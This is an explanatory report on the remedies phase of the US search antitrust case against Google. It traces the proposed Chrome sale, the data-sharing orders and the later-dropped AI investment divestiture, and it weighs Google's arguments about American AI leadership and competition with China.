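# Google's appeal to American AI leadership and China in the search antitrust remedies case

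## The 2024 monopoly ruling and the first proposed remedies

The US Department of Justice and 11 states filed *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case about internet search, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on October 20, 2020. A second group of states, led by Colorado, brought a companion suit. On August 5, 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. He then had to decide on remedies, which are court orders meant to restore competition and prevent further violations. The Justice Department and the states (the plaintiffs) asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, share search data with rivals and give up its investments in competing artificial intelligence products. Google replied that such orders would damage American technological leadership, and from April 2025 it cited the race with China.

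### What Mehta found

Under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute at the root of US antitrust law, a company may keep a monopoly it won with a better product, but it may not hold on to one by shutting rivals out. Mehta found that Google had done this in two US markets. One is general search services, which are engines such as Google and Microsoft's Bing that answer queries on any subject from an index of the web. The other is general search text advertising, the text ads that appear with the results.

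Google handled 80% of US search queries in 2009 and 89.2% in 2020. Its share on mobile devices was nearly 95%. Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine in the industry, but he objected to how it reached users.

Google reached many users through default agreements, contracts under which it pays a browser developer, phone maker or wireless carrier to make Google the preset search engine. Mehta summarized his ruling a year later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). He wrote that the preset positions were the most efficient channels for distributing a search engine and that Google had spent billions to secure them. Users can change the preset engine in the settings, but Mehta found that people carry out the vast majority of searches by habit.

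The payments also discouraged Google's partners from steering queries to other search engines, because the partners earned a share of Google's advertising revenue. Apple, which Mehta considered "a fierce potential competitor" in search, stayed out of the market because of Google's payments. Makers of phones that run Android, Google's mobile operating system, had even less choice. They could hardly sell a phone without Google's app store, the Play Store, and Google's contracts required them to preinstall Chrome and put a Google search box on the home screen.

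Rivals that received fewer queries had worse search engines because engineers improve rankings using records of what people type and which results they choose. Better results bring more users, more users bring advertisers, and the advertising money pays for further improvement. Mehta called the volume of queries and associated data "scale" and treated it as a necessary input for a search engine. Google's contracts gave it most of the queries, so rivals lacked scale and investors saw little reason to fund new entrants. Google could also charge advertisers more than competition would have allowed while the quality of its text ads declined.

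Generative AI played a small part in the ruling. Mehta cited its integration into search engines as perhaps the clearest example of competition improving search quality. No witness at the liability trial testified that chatbots threatened search engines in the near term, and Mehta did not find that Google had done anything unlawful in AI.

### What antitrust remedies are for

The Sherman Act empowers courts to "prevent and restrain" violations. Remedies in a government suit are therefore forward-looking, and judges have wide discretion over them. The plaintiffs took four aims for a remedy from earlier cases, chiefly the government's suit against Microsoft a generation before: to free the market from the exclusionary conduct, remove barriers to competition, deny the violator the fruits of the violation, and prevent it from monopolizing the same or related markets. In Google's case, the fruits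 included the search data that it had gathered and its rivals lacked.

The last aim allows an order to go beyond the conduct that the court condemned. If an order bans one contract, the company can look for another way to get the same result, and the Supreme Court has held that judges may block such workarounds in advance. It has also allowed remedies to extend to related markets. The main legal question about AI in the Google case became how far this principle extends.

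Lawyers divide remedies into structural and behavioral ones. A structural remedy changes what a company owns, usually through a forced sale, or divestiture. A behavioral remedy changes what the company does, for example by banning certain contracts or requiring it to share data. A sale removes the means and motive to favor one's own product, and once it is complete the court has little to supervise. But it is hard to reverse and can break up something that worked well as a whole. Behavioral rules leave the company intact, but somebody has to monitor it for years, and a company that still has the old incentives will look for loopholes.

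Two precedents dominate American discussion of the choice between breakups and conduct rules. The telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984 under a settlement with the government. In 2001, an appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft, and the company instead accepted limits on its conduct. ITIF's *Remedies in DOJ v. Google (Part II)* (2024), from a Washington think tank critical of the plaintiffs, treated AT&T as a warning about breakups and Microsoft as proof that narrow conduct rules are adequate. The plaintiffs disagreed about Microsoft, citing the appeals court's remark that conduct remedies "may be unavailing" when years have passed since the violation began. Google's violation had lasted more than a decade.

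### The October framework

The plaintiffs first outlined possible remedies on October 8, 2024, in the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Remedy Framework* (2024). The framework listed orders they were considering, and they reserved the right to add or remove some as they gathered evidence. It sorted the harms from Google's conduct into four areas: the distribution of search, the accumulation of data, the generation and display of results, and advertising. The options included limits on default agreements and "behavioral and structural remedies" to stop Google from using Chrome, the Play Store and Android to favor its own search engine.

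The outline addressed AI throughout, though press coverage focused on a possible breakup. Meyer (2024), in *The U.S. wants to stop Google from monopolizing the nascent AI search*, identified AI as the larger story the next day. The plaintiffs counted AI summaries and agents among the emerging ways people would reach search. They considered requiring Google to share the models behind its AI-assisted search features and to let websites opt out of having their content used in its AI products while still appearing in ordinary search results.

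That last idea came from a worry about bargaining power. Some AI tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Publishers often own these documents, and they need to appear in Google's results, so Google could obtain material for its AI on terms that no rival could match. The Department of Justice called this "an emerging barrier to competition." In the same filing, it conceded that AI was "not a substitute for general search" and based its case on how it expected search to change.

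One line near the end of the October outline, under administration and enforcement, raised the possibility of barring Google from holding a stake in the success of its search competitors. In November this became a plan to make Google sell AI investments. Google responded to the outline by pointing to AI as a source of new competition, in a statement that JD Supra's *DOJ Suggests a Framework for Remedies to Pry Power Away from Google* reproduced.

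### The November proposal

On November 20 the plaintiffs filed an initial proposed final judgment, the order they wanted Mehta to adopt, and explained it in the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2024). Most of its terms would have run for ten years. The plaintiffs argued that the terms depended on one another because a rival would fail if it lacked either access to users or the data to produce good results.

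The main structural demand was the sale of Chrome. More than 30 percent of searches pass through the browser, according to a later Department of Justice filing. No competitor could bargain for the browser's default search position while Google owned it. The proposal would also have barred Google from reentering the browser market for five years.

The plaintiffs offered Google a choice on Android. Google could sell the operating system at the outset, or keep it and accept rules against using it to favor Google search. If the rules failed or Google evaded them, the court could order a sale. The Department of Justice modeled this design on the case against the United Shoe Machinery Corporation, in which a court first tried milder measures. When those did not produce workable competition, the Supreme Court in 1968 told the lower court to consider splitting the company in two. The plaintiffs acknowledged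 that an immediate sale of Android might draw significant objections from Google and others.

The payment ban addressed the conduct at the center of Mehta's findings. It would have barred Google from offering Apple anything of value for default status, placement or preinstallation. A similar ban, with limited exceptions, would have covered other companies' devices and browsers. These bans were much broader than a ban on exclusive contracts, because Google could not have paid even for a position it shared with rivals. Google would also have had to show a choice screen, which is a menu of search engines, to anyone using its browser who had not already picked a search engine.

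Several provisions dealt with the gap in scale:

- Google would have had to open its search index, the catalog of web pages from which it draws results, to rivals and potential rivals at marginal cost, meaning the added cost of serving them.
- It would have had to give them data about users' searches and about ads for ten years at no charge, with privacy safeguards.
- For ten years it would have had to syndicate its results, that is, supply them for rivals to show as their own, along with ranking signals and information about how it interprets queries. This covered only queries from the United States.
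- It would have had to syndicate search text ads too, for terms of one year.

The plaintiffs reasoned that a new engine could start with Google's results and replace them as its own technology improved. They wanted a Technical Committee of experts to help them and the court enforce the judgment, as a similar committee had done in the Microsoft case. Google would also have had to appoint an internal compliance officer. The Colorado group further demanded that Google pay for a national campaign to tell people about other search engines, possibly with short-term payments to users who chose one.

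### The AI provisions

The November proposal treated AI investments as part of the ownership problem, next to Chrome. Google could not have owned or acquired "any investment or interest" in a search or search text ad rival, in a search distributor, or in a "rival query-based AI product or ads technology." The rule had no minimum size, so a small stake without control counted. Google would have had to disclose such holdings, stop using them at once to discourage competing products, and sell them within six months. (The overview in the same document has Google selling them "immediately"; the six-month limit comes from the detailed account.)

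The Department of Justice did not name any companies in its summary. The best-known holding that fit the description was Google's minority stake in Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude.

A separate provision would have required Google to get prior approval from the United States for "investments in, collaborations with, or acquisitions of" competitors or potential competitors in search or search text ads. The word "collaborations" covered partnerships in which Google bought no shares, and "potential competitors" could include an AI company that had no search engine yet but might build one. Allowing deals that the government approved was in tension with the first provision, which barred Google outright from acquiring an interest in a rival.

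The plaintiffs described the AI products they meant by their relation to search, calling them "query-based" in one place and "search or search ads-related AI products" in another, but the summary gives no general definition of an "AI product." Their wording plainly covers a chatbot that answers users' questions but not a system that designs drugs. The difficult case is a company that sells a general-purpose model for many uses, including question answering. A stake in such a company covers all of its business, so the sale would also have cut Google's tie to work unrelated to search.

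The plaintiffs wanted to keep Google from using Gemini, its chatbot and family of models, or data related to it, to give its search engine an advantage. They did not ask Google to sell Gemini, and nothing in the summary would have stopped Google from developing it. The proposals would also have given publishers the right to keep their content out of the training of language models and out of AI-generated answers, and barred Google from signing exclusive agreements with publishers. These rules would have affected how Google built and distributed AI, but much less directly than the investment rules would have affected the companies it had backed.

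The plaintiffs addressed AI because they expected the next challenge to Google to come from there. The Department of Justice described query-based AI as "the most likely long-term path for a new generation of search competitors." If Google owned part of those competitors, they might have less reason to attack its search business. If Google could tie up distribution for chatbots as it had for search engines, it could close that market to rivals even after the court reopened search. This concern had grown by the time of the remedies trial. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later said those proceedings were as much about keeping Google's dominance from carrying over into generative AI as about competition among search engines.

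The argument was stronger for distribution than for investments. Mehta had found that Google used default agreements to exclude search engines for more than a decade. The same phone makers and browsers could carry a chatbot, so a ban on similar contracts for AI followed closely from what Google had done. He had made no comparable finding about stakes in AI companies. The executive summary predicts that such stakes would reduce competition but gives no example of an AI developer that had held back because Google was a shareholder. The plaintiffs also did not discuss what a developer would lose if a large investor had to sell within six months. They were still collecting evidence, and their revised proposal, due on March 7, 2025, dropped the forced sale of AI holdings.

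## What Google said about AI leadership and China

Google responded to the first outline of remedies by warning about American leadership in AI. It first mentioned China six months later, after several of its supporters had done so.

### How the wording changed

Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, responded to the plaintiffs' October 2024 outline the day they filed it, in a post titled *DOJ's radical and sweeping proposals risk hurting consumers, businesses, and developers*. Most of the post dealt with privacy, phone prices and the revenue of browser makers such as Mozilla. One passage concerned AI, and Fortune (2024) quoted it the next day. Mulholland wrote that "competition globally is fierce," that AI had no settled winners, and that the government risked distorting investment by "putting its thumb on the scale." The post did not name any foreign rival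 or mention national security.

Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, took a sharper tone in November in a statement titled *DOJ’s staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America’s global technological leadership*. MLex's *Google condemns US DOJ's remedy proposal, 'interventionist' agenda in search-monopoly suit* (2024) carried the statement within hours of the plaintiffs' filing. Walker tied American leadership to Google's own spending, saying the proposal would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence." He also introduced a foreign threat, saying Google would have to disclose its innovations and Americans' search queries to "unknown foreign and domestic companies," but did not say which countries these companies might come from.

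In December Google filed its own proposal, which would have loosened its default agreements and left Chrome, Android and its data alone. The accompanying post, *Our remedies proposal in DOJ’s search distribution case*, refers to the companies earlier described as unknown as "foreign and domestic rivals" and says the harm would come "at a critical juncture." Google appended what it called key legal excerpts from the filing. The excerpts say that remedies must match the violation, that judges should not act as central planners, and that forced sharing can reduce the incentive to invest. None of them mentions foreign competition or national security.

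By March 2025, Google was citing national security in its statements. Peter Schottenfels, a Google spokesman, told CFO Dive that the plaintiffs' revised proposal would harm "America's consumers, economy and national security." TechRadar's *The US government still wants Google to sell off Chrome* quoted an earlier Google statement with similar wording.

According to Michigan Public (2025), Google named China on April 20, the night before the remedies trial opened. In Google's *DOJ’s sweeping remedies would harm America’s economy and technological leadership*, Mulholland wrote that the United States was in a "fiercely competitive global race with China" and that Google was at the forefront of the American companies making breakthroughs. The post's opening paragraph also cited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, alongside ChatGPT as evidence that Google already faced strong competition. Mulholland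 did not explain how any of the remedies would help DeepSeek or another Chinese company.

The only specific national security risk Google named in the April post was from separating Chrome and Android from the company. Some coverage was imprecise about this, and Newsio's *Google says DOJ’s proposal for breakup would harm U.S.* applied the same wording to data sharing.

Donald Trump had become president since December, and in January DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. Either event could explain the new wording, though this is a guess about Google's motives.

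By the end of the hearing, Google had again stopped mentioning China. In *DOJ's extreme proposals will hurt consumers and America's tech leadership*, from May 2025, it referred to a "global technology race" and listed DeepSeek among five fast-growing AI services. When Mehta issued his decision that September, Mulholland (2025), in *Read our statement on today’s decision in the case involving Google Search*, cited AI only as a source of competition. The leadership theme returned with the notice of appeal. Mulholland (2026), in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, argued that data sharing would discourage competitors from building their own products and so stifle the innovation that keeps the country "at the forefront of global technology." Walker's 2024 warning had mainly concerned Google's own investment rather than its rivals' innovation.

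### Four causal claims

Google's argument combines four causal claims. Google usually gave each a sentence or two, so the discussion below sets out what would have to be true for each to hold.

**The remedies would chill AI investment.** This argument covers two kinds of spending, one of which is Google's investment in other companies, which the November proposal would have restricted directly. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, gave the main examples in *How DOJ’s Proposal to Break Up Google Would Hurt U.S. Competitiveness in AI*, which were $2 billion for Anthropic in 2023 and $2.7 billion for the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. American AI would lose only if other investors failed to fill the gap. *Banning Investments in AI is a Cure Worse Than the Purported Disease* (2025), from CCIA, a technology trade group that opposed the remedies,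 put US venture investment in AI at roughly $290 billion over five years. Google's two deals equal less than 2% of that. The comparison is rough, and a developer that depends on one large backer could still suffer from a forced sale.

The other kind is Google's own research and development, on which Google said it spent $49 billion in 2024. The argument is that if Google had to share the results, new research would earn it less, so it would do less. This argument assumes that the shared material would include much of what the research produces, and that Google would respond to stronger rivals by cutting back. Google might instead spend more to stay ahead of them.

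Google argued that a government-appointed committee would slow product design. For AI, this would be true only if the Technical Committee had the power to approve or delay AI products and worked slowly enough to matter. A committee that must approve products in advance can delay a launch, while one that checks compliance afterward takes up some engineers' time. In April Google described a committee with power over products before launch, one that would "regulate the design and development of our products." Walker's only detailed example in November was about choice screens. Google would have to show two of them on its own Pixel phones, and the committee would approve their design. That is a real power over design, but it covers how a phone offers search engines, so it is little evidence that the committee could slow AI products.

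**Data sharing would expose Americans' queries and Google's technology to foreign firms.** The privacy half of this claim holds only if foreign companies qualify for the data and the safeguards fail. Privacy was a serious concern, and the Justice Department had acknowledged it in its own outline, as Mulholland pointed out in October. But Google's posts left out the limits on who could receive the data. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Robust Google Search Antitrust Remedies for an Uncertain AI Future*, which supported strong remedies, noted that the plaintiffs would have given the data only to qualified competitors that met privacy and security standards. Such standards do not by themselves exclude foreign-owned companies, so Google had a point about foreign recipients. Mehta's judgment later made national security an explicit condition.

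The technology half of Google's argument depends on whether the shared material would help a foreign company catch up in AI. Search data and a web index do help a chatbot give current answers, but it is less clear that they are what a Chinese developer lacks, since DeepSeek had built its model without court-ordered access to Google's.

**Separating Chrome and Android would weaken security.** This is the most concrete of the four claims. Chrome's Safe Browsing feature, which warns people about dangerous websites, uses signals from many Google products, and Google argued from the start that a separation would make security flaws harder to patch. The claim holds if no buyer could rebuild those protections or purchase them from Google during a transition, so much depends on the buyer, and none had been chosen. Even if the claim is right, weaker security might not affect who leads in AI.

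### Supporters outside court

Trump discussed Google and China before Google did. Bloomberg News editor-in-chief John Micklethwait interviewed him in Chicago on October 15, 2024, a week after the plaintiffs' outline, and asked about breaking up the company. According to Rev's transcript, *Trump Speaks In Chicago*, Trump first complained that Google showed only bad stories about him and called it "rigged." When Micklethwait concluded that Trump would break up the company, Trump replied, "I'd do something," then gave Google credit for its power. "We don't want China to have these companies," he said. "Right now, China is afraid of Google." A little later he suggested making Google fairer "without breaking it up."

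So Trump thought a breakup would harm the country, but he did not mention AI in this exchange, and he left room for other remedies. His running mate, J.D. Vance, had taken the opposite position in July, saying the government should "absolutely" break Google up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump teeters on DOJ’s Google breakup proposal*.

In *Trump: “China is Afraid of Google”*, Rebecca Grant of the Lexington Institute, a defense think tank, called Trump's remark a sign of a growing bipartisan consensus that technology companies are on the front line against China. The article printed what it labeled Trump's "full paragraph" on Google, but began the quotation just after the words "I'd do something." After the November proposal, Grant linked the sale of Chrome to the AI race more directly in *Google, Chrome and U.S. National Security*. She wrote that search results are rich material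 for training AI models and that private companies have far more money to invest in AI than the government does.

That month, The Wall Street Journal's editorial board also wrote that the proposals "could benefit China" during a "high-stakes race" for the lead in AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) circulated the editorial in *ICYMI The Wall Street Journal* (2024), a release from its campaign against the remedies. The release also cited Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, who had written that overreaching antitrust enforcement helps foreign companies gain dominance.

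Most of these statements didn't explain how China would gain from Google's losses. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, tried to explain this in February 2025. CCIA argued that Google would face limits on AI deals while DeepSeek, Baidu and Tencent kept investing with Chinese state support. It said other American companies might also scale back their ambitions if they expected success to bring similar restrictions. But Microsoft would also be free to invest, as Wagener acknowledged. The Journal's board itself expected Microsoft's Bing to gain the most, because it could pay less for default positions. If American rivals gained what Google lost, the United States might lose little or nothing.

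Google's argument about national leadership depends on other American companies being unable to replace what Google contributes, and the best reason to think they couldn't is scale. ITIF (2024) drew on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that large firms often have the strongest incentives and the greatest ability to take expensive risks. On this view, the United States leads because Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta spend heavily on research and compete with one another, while China subsidizes favored firms. This is a serious argument against shrinking such companies, but it applies less well to a ban on default payments, which would leave Google about as large as before and might even save it billions of dollars a year.

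Castro made the most detailed case against the AI provisions. It rested on the plaintiffs' definition of an AI product as any application, feature or tool "that involves artificial intelligence capabilities." Under that definition, Google could not buy a video generator for its presentation software or an AI security tool to protect its users, though neither product competes with search. The plaintiffs' own summary described a narrower target, rival products that answer queries, so Castro's objection was strongest as a criticism of the drafting, and a tighter definition would have addressed much of it.

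Google is a member of the trade groups CCIA and NetChoice. NetChoice warned that a breakup would leave "China looming." The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, published a piece with a closing passage almost identical to NetChoice's. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counted at least 771 outside organizations that Amazon, Google or Facebook had funded since 2015.

But Google also funds institutions that host its critics. Its published 2025 list of the politically engaged groups that receive its largest policy contributions includes Georgetown University, home of the Knight-Georgetown Institute. The Brookings Institution, which published one of the sharpest replies to the national champion argument, discloses Google as a donor. A group's funding is a reason to check its reasoning, but not a very good predictor of which side it will take.

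### The case for competition at home

Google's critics agreed that the contest with China mattered but disagreed with Google about how to win it. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, had set out their position in *Digital Competition with China Starts with Competition at Home* (2020), published the year the search case began. He argued that China picks and supports a handful of national champions, and that dominant American companies were in effect asking for the same treatment. He thought the United States would do better to rely on domestic competition, which pushes companies to innovate.

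Lina Khan applied this to AI a few days after leaving the Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust agency, which she had chaired under President Biden. *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants* (Khan, 2025) called DeepSeek, a Chinese company, "the canary in the coal mine." DeepSeek had challenged the American technology giants cheaply, even though they had money, data and computing power, and US export controls kept the most advanced chips from their Chinese rivals. Khan argued that this happened because the giants had protected their dominance by buying some competitors and excluding others.

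Khan's main example from Google was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, but in her account the company made little use of it until researchers left to join or found other firms. Brookings' *DeepSeek is not a good reason for Big Tech to become more powerful* (2025) added that Google engineers had built a chatbot more than two years before ChatGPT, but management held it back, perhaps because it threatened search advertising. This reasoning matches an argument economists associate with Kenneth Arrow, that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from an invention that replaces the monopolist's own profitable product.

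Khan also cited Boeing as a warning. Washington had treated the company as a de facto national champion, and that status probably helped it win approval to acquire McDonnell Douglas, its last domestic rival, in 1997. She blamed the merger for damaging Boeing's culture and for later safety problems. By contrast, she credited the antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft with helping to create the conditions for Silicon Valley's rise.

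National Review's *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy* (2025) drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success. It argued that if a newcomer could get past the supposedly insurmountable barriers to entry, the barriers were low and the incumbents were not monopolies in need of regulation. DeepSeek is weak evidence for either side. American AI already had several strong competitors when DeepSeek's model appeared, so a lack of domestic rivalry does not easily explain its success. And training a good model does not get a company a default position on the iPhone, which was the kind of barrier Mehta had found in search.

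The startup examples are mixed too. The Brookings commentary listed Anthropic among the disruptive newcomers that made breakthroughs without being national champions, but Google had invested billions of dollars in it. The transformer also came from a dominant company, Google, which published the research for others to use. Large companies seem to have been good at financing early AI research but slower to sell products that threatened their main business. If so, that is a reason to let Google keep its research and investments while opening the distribution channels it had closed.

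Among Google's critics, the Knight-Georgetown Institute had the best quantitative evidence. In 1956 an antitrust settlement required AT&T to license its patents, including those on the transistor. Research the institute cited found that this raised innovation by 12% compared with similar patents outside the settlement, mostly through small, young companies. This case counts against Google's claim that sharing discourages innovation. But AT&T shared inventions it had already disclosed in patents, whereas Google would have to supply fresh data for years. Google's rivals could come to depend on that supply in a way AT&T's licensees did not.

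Other critics answered the security claim directly. Laurel Kilgour argued in the American Economic Liberties Project's *US v. Google Remedies Day 1* (2025) that dependence on one company would "create a single point of failure." Gail Slater, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told reporters the same day that "nothing will advance AI faster than an open and competitive marketplace" (*Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Remarks Before Opening Arguments*). Google's appeal to the race with China had not won over the Trump administration officials prosecuting the case.

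## The withdrawn AI divestiture and the 2025 trial

On March 7, 2025, less than seven weeks after Trump took office, the plaintiffs filed a revised proposed judgment. They still wanted Google to sell Chrome and stop paying for search defaults, but they no longer asked Mehta to make it sell its AI investments. Instead, Google would have to notify them before investing in, collaborating with or acquiring a competitor or potential competitor in search or search text ads.

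### Why the plaintiffs dropped the forced sale

In the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the plaintiffs attributed the change to evidence from discovery, the pretrial exchange of documents and testimony, of a risk that the ban "could cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space." They did not describe the evidence or the consequences. They still worried that Google could use its "sizable capital to exercise influence in AI companies," and proposed the notice rule to review future deals. Under the revised proposal, Google could keep every stake it already held.

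The summary does not mention China or national security, though Google had raised national security with the department shortly before. Sisco and Alba reported in *Google urges Trump DoJ to reverse course on breaking up company* that Google's representatives met department officials in late February and asked them to back away from a breakup. According to their unnamed sources, the company argued that its importance to the economy and national security called for a softer approach, but it did not identify specific threats from the proposals. Reuters' *Alphabet's Google urges US government to avoid breaking up firm, source says* also relied on an unnamed source. Google said on the record that it routinely met with the department about the case, so the meeting itself is fairly certain, but the details of the conversation come from anonymous accounts.

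Anthropic had gone to court in mid-February, telling Mehta that the November proposal had "blindsided" it, according to MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025). Google held a minority stake in Anthropic, with no votes, board seat or exclusive rights to its technology. MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* quoted Anthropic's main argument, that a forced, fast sale could depress its market value and make it harder to raise money. Anthropic also described a "tight race" between companies and said the ban would give an "unjustified windfall" to larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini.

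Two weeks later, the plaintiffs opposed Anthropic's request to submit written testimony from Tom Brown, one of its founders, although they accepted a friend-of-the-court brief. MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle* reported that they objected because they would need to question Brown and obtain more documents, and there was too little time before the hearing. A week later, they dropped their request for a forced sale.

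Anthropic's objection fits the stated reason better than Google's does, because a sale that weakened a smaller AI developer and helped its larger rivals would be an obvious unintended consequence. But the plaintiffs said their evidence came from discovery, and they had not yet questioned Anthropic's witness about its claims. Sisco and Alba reported that employees of Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity, an AI search company, had been deposed by then, and any of them could have supplied the evidence.

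The case for Google's influence is weaker. Google had asked the department to give up the breakup, but the department still sought the sale of Chrome, the part Google's security warnings had addressed most specifically. Politics may still have played a part. The law firm Mintz, in *DOJ Scraps Proposal to Require Google to Sell AI Investments*, read the change as the first concrete sign that Trump's Justice Department would scrutinize AI less closely than Biden's had. Mintz also wrote that Google had defended its AI investments on national security grounds, but the Google statement it quoted was about a chill on investment. When Bloomberg reported on the meeting, the department was already weighing whether limits on AI investments should apply only to future deals. None of this establishes that either company caused the change.

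Anthropic then objected to the notice rule, which it feared would discourage Google from investing again. The plaintiffs replied that Anthropic's "highly speculative and generalized hope" of more money from Google gave it no right to join the case, according to MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025). MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025) reported that Mehta refused to let Anthropic intervene, noting that neither company had said Google wanted to invest again. In May, Anthropic filed a friend-of-the-court brief with two technology industry groups, Engine Advocacy and TechNet. techpartner.news' *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment* quoted the warning that without Google's partnerships and investments, only the largest technology companies, "including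 Google itself," would dominate the AI frontier.

### The opening of the hearing

Mehta heard opening statements on April 21, evidence from April 22 to May 9, and closing arguments on May 30. Nearly 50 witnesses testified in person or through depositions.

Before the opening statements, Gail Slater told reporters that competition would advance AI faster than monopoly, and that without a remedy Google would control much of the internet for the next decade, including new technologies such as AI. Google had called the proposals "dangerous" and "irresponsible." Slater answered that the real danger was Google's threat to free speech and free markets, and that leaving its monopoly abuse alone would be irresponsible. She was responding more to Google's choice of words than to its claims about security, which the department addressed later in its briefs.

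She also stressed that the case had begun in Trump's first term and that 49 states supported it. In court, the department's lead lawyer, David Dahlquist, called the remedies "non-partisan" and said they had the department's full support, according to techpartner.news' *Google could use AI to extend search monopoly, DOJ says*. Coming after the March revision, these statements signaled to Mehta that the new administration was not retreating from the rest of the case.

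### Google's counterproposal

Google argued that the law allowed Mehta to do little more than ban the kinds of exclusive contract he had condemned. The US District Court for the District of Columbia set out the terms it offered:

- Google could not require phone makers to take its search engine, Chrome or Gemini in order to get the Play Store or its other apps.
- It could not stop phone makers or wireless carriers from preloading or promoting rival search engines, browsers or AI assistants.
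- It could still pay for placement on phones, but only one position at a time. A payment for a search box on the home screen, for example, could not depend on the phone also carrying Chrome.
- Apple, Mozilla and other browser developers could choose different default search engines for different devices or for private browsing, and could change their defaults every year.

These terms would have lasted three years, compared with up to ten under the plaintiffs' proposal. Google would have appointed a compliance officer and reported annually, but it would not have sold anything or shared data with rivals.

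By covering Gemini in its proposed remedy, Google accepted that Mehta could restrict exclusive contracts for AI products, even though he had found no violation in AI. But it did not accept that he could ban payments for distributing Gemini or make the company share data that would help rival chatbots.

The plaintiffs agreed with Google's restrictions but considered them insufficient, because Google would keep winning the defaults as long as it could pay more. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT at OpenAI, testified that OpenAI could not outspend Google for distribution even through an independent Chrome, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025).

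Google's internal documents also gave the plaintiffs direct evidence for their worry about AI distribution. Rick Osterloh, who ran Google's devices and platforms business, had written that the Gemini part of a deal with Samsung felt "like a must win." He wanted the deal to require Samsung to include Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone. A 2025 planning document described Chrome as a "critical Gemini distribution channel."

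### Pichai on AI and research spending

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified on April 30 that Google had spent roughly $49 billion on AI research and development and ranked among the top two or three companies in AI spending, according to Connecticut Public's *In court, CEO Sundar Pichai defends Google against the DOJ's 'extraordinary' proposals* (2025). The $49 billion matches Google's own figure for its 2024 research and development spending, so it probably covers more than AI.

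He objected mainly to data sharing. If Google had to hand over its search index and ranking information, he said, rivals could use them to reverse-engineer its technology. "It's not clear to me how to fund all the innovation we do," he told the court, if Google had to give it away at marginal cost. Courthouse News' *Google CEO warns feds' antitrust remedies could crush search engine* (2025) reported this as a warning about investment in search. Search Engine Land quoted him as saying it would be "unviable" for Google to continue its research and development.

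Lower returns from search would weaken American AI only if they also reduced Google's spending on AI. They could, because search supplies much of the money Google invests elsewhere. But Pichai also testified that AI would "deeply transform Google Search," which gives Google a strong reason to keep spending on AI even if search becomes less profitable. His forecast of lower returns assumed that rivals could copy Google's engine, and he made it as head of the company facing the order.

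The two sides disagreed about that assumption. Google cited its executives and James Allan, its search engine expert, who it said had confirmed that rivals could reverse engineer its technology. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025) said that even Google's expert agreed rivals could not clone the search engine. Gabriel Weinberg, who runs the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, called the idea "extremely far-fetched" and said a copy would be a poor business strategy anyway. The proposal included some protection against simple copying. A company had to show a plan to invest and compete before it received data or results, and the supply of Google's results would shrink over time. Google replied that the plaintiffs had not defined the size of that reduction.

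The plaintiffs also argued that competition would make Google invest more. Their best evidence came from Google's planning documents for Chrome. Between 2017 and 2021, search revenue through the browser grew 19% a year, while investment in Chrome grew 6%. A 2024 presentation described Chrome's product teams as underfunded. But Chrome is a mature product, and Google might treat AI research very differently.

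Koenig (2025) reported in *CEO Asked How Rivals Can Possibly Match Google Money* that Mehta asked Pichai how rival search engines could hope to match Google's resources. Google publicly presented its spending as a national advantage, but in a monopoly case the same spending could look like a barrier that keeps American rivals out.

### DeepSeek and the query estimates

Google's witnesses described AI as a field with strong competitors. Pichai said OpenAI led and Gemini lagged behind. Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, described chatbots and search engines as overlapping circles. She said people could ask either a factual question, but tended to choose chatbots for homework help, brainstorming or companionship. She testified that US search queries had still risen 1.5% to 2% since Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

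Courthouse News did not report any comment by Pichai on DeepSeek. The Chinese company did appear in Google's estimates of how many queries the leading chatbots received on March 28, 2025:

| Chatbot | Estimated queries that day | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | 71% |
| Meta AI | over 200 million | 12% |
| Gemini | 140 million | 8% |
| Grok | 75 million | 4% |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | 3% |
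| Perplexity | 30 million | 2% |

DeepSeek's 50 million queries were 2.9% of a total of 1.695 billion. The other five services, all American, received about 97%. The true total is a little higher, because this calculation uses 200 million for Meta AI.

The estimates support Google's claim that it did not dominate chatbots. They also suggest that the American lead in this market did not depend on Google, since ChatGPT received more than eight times as many queries as Gemini. But the estimates leave out Google's AI Overviews, which reached people through search. In December 2024, AI Overviews handled almost thirty times as many searches as Perplexity, according to the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025).

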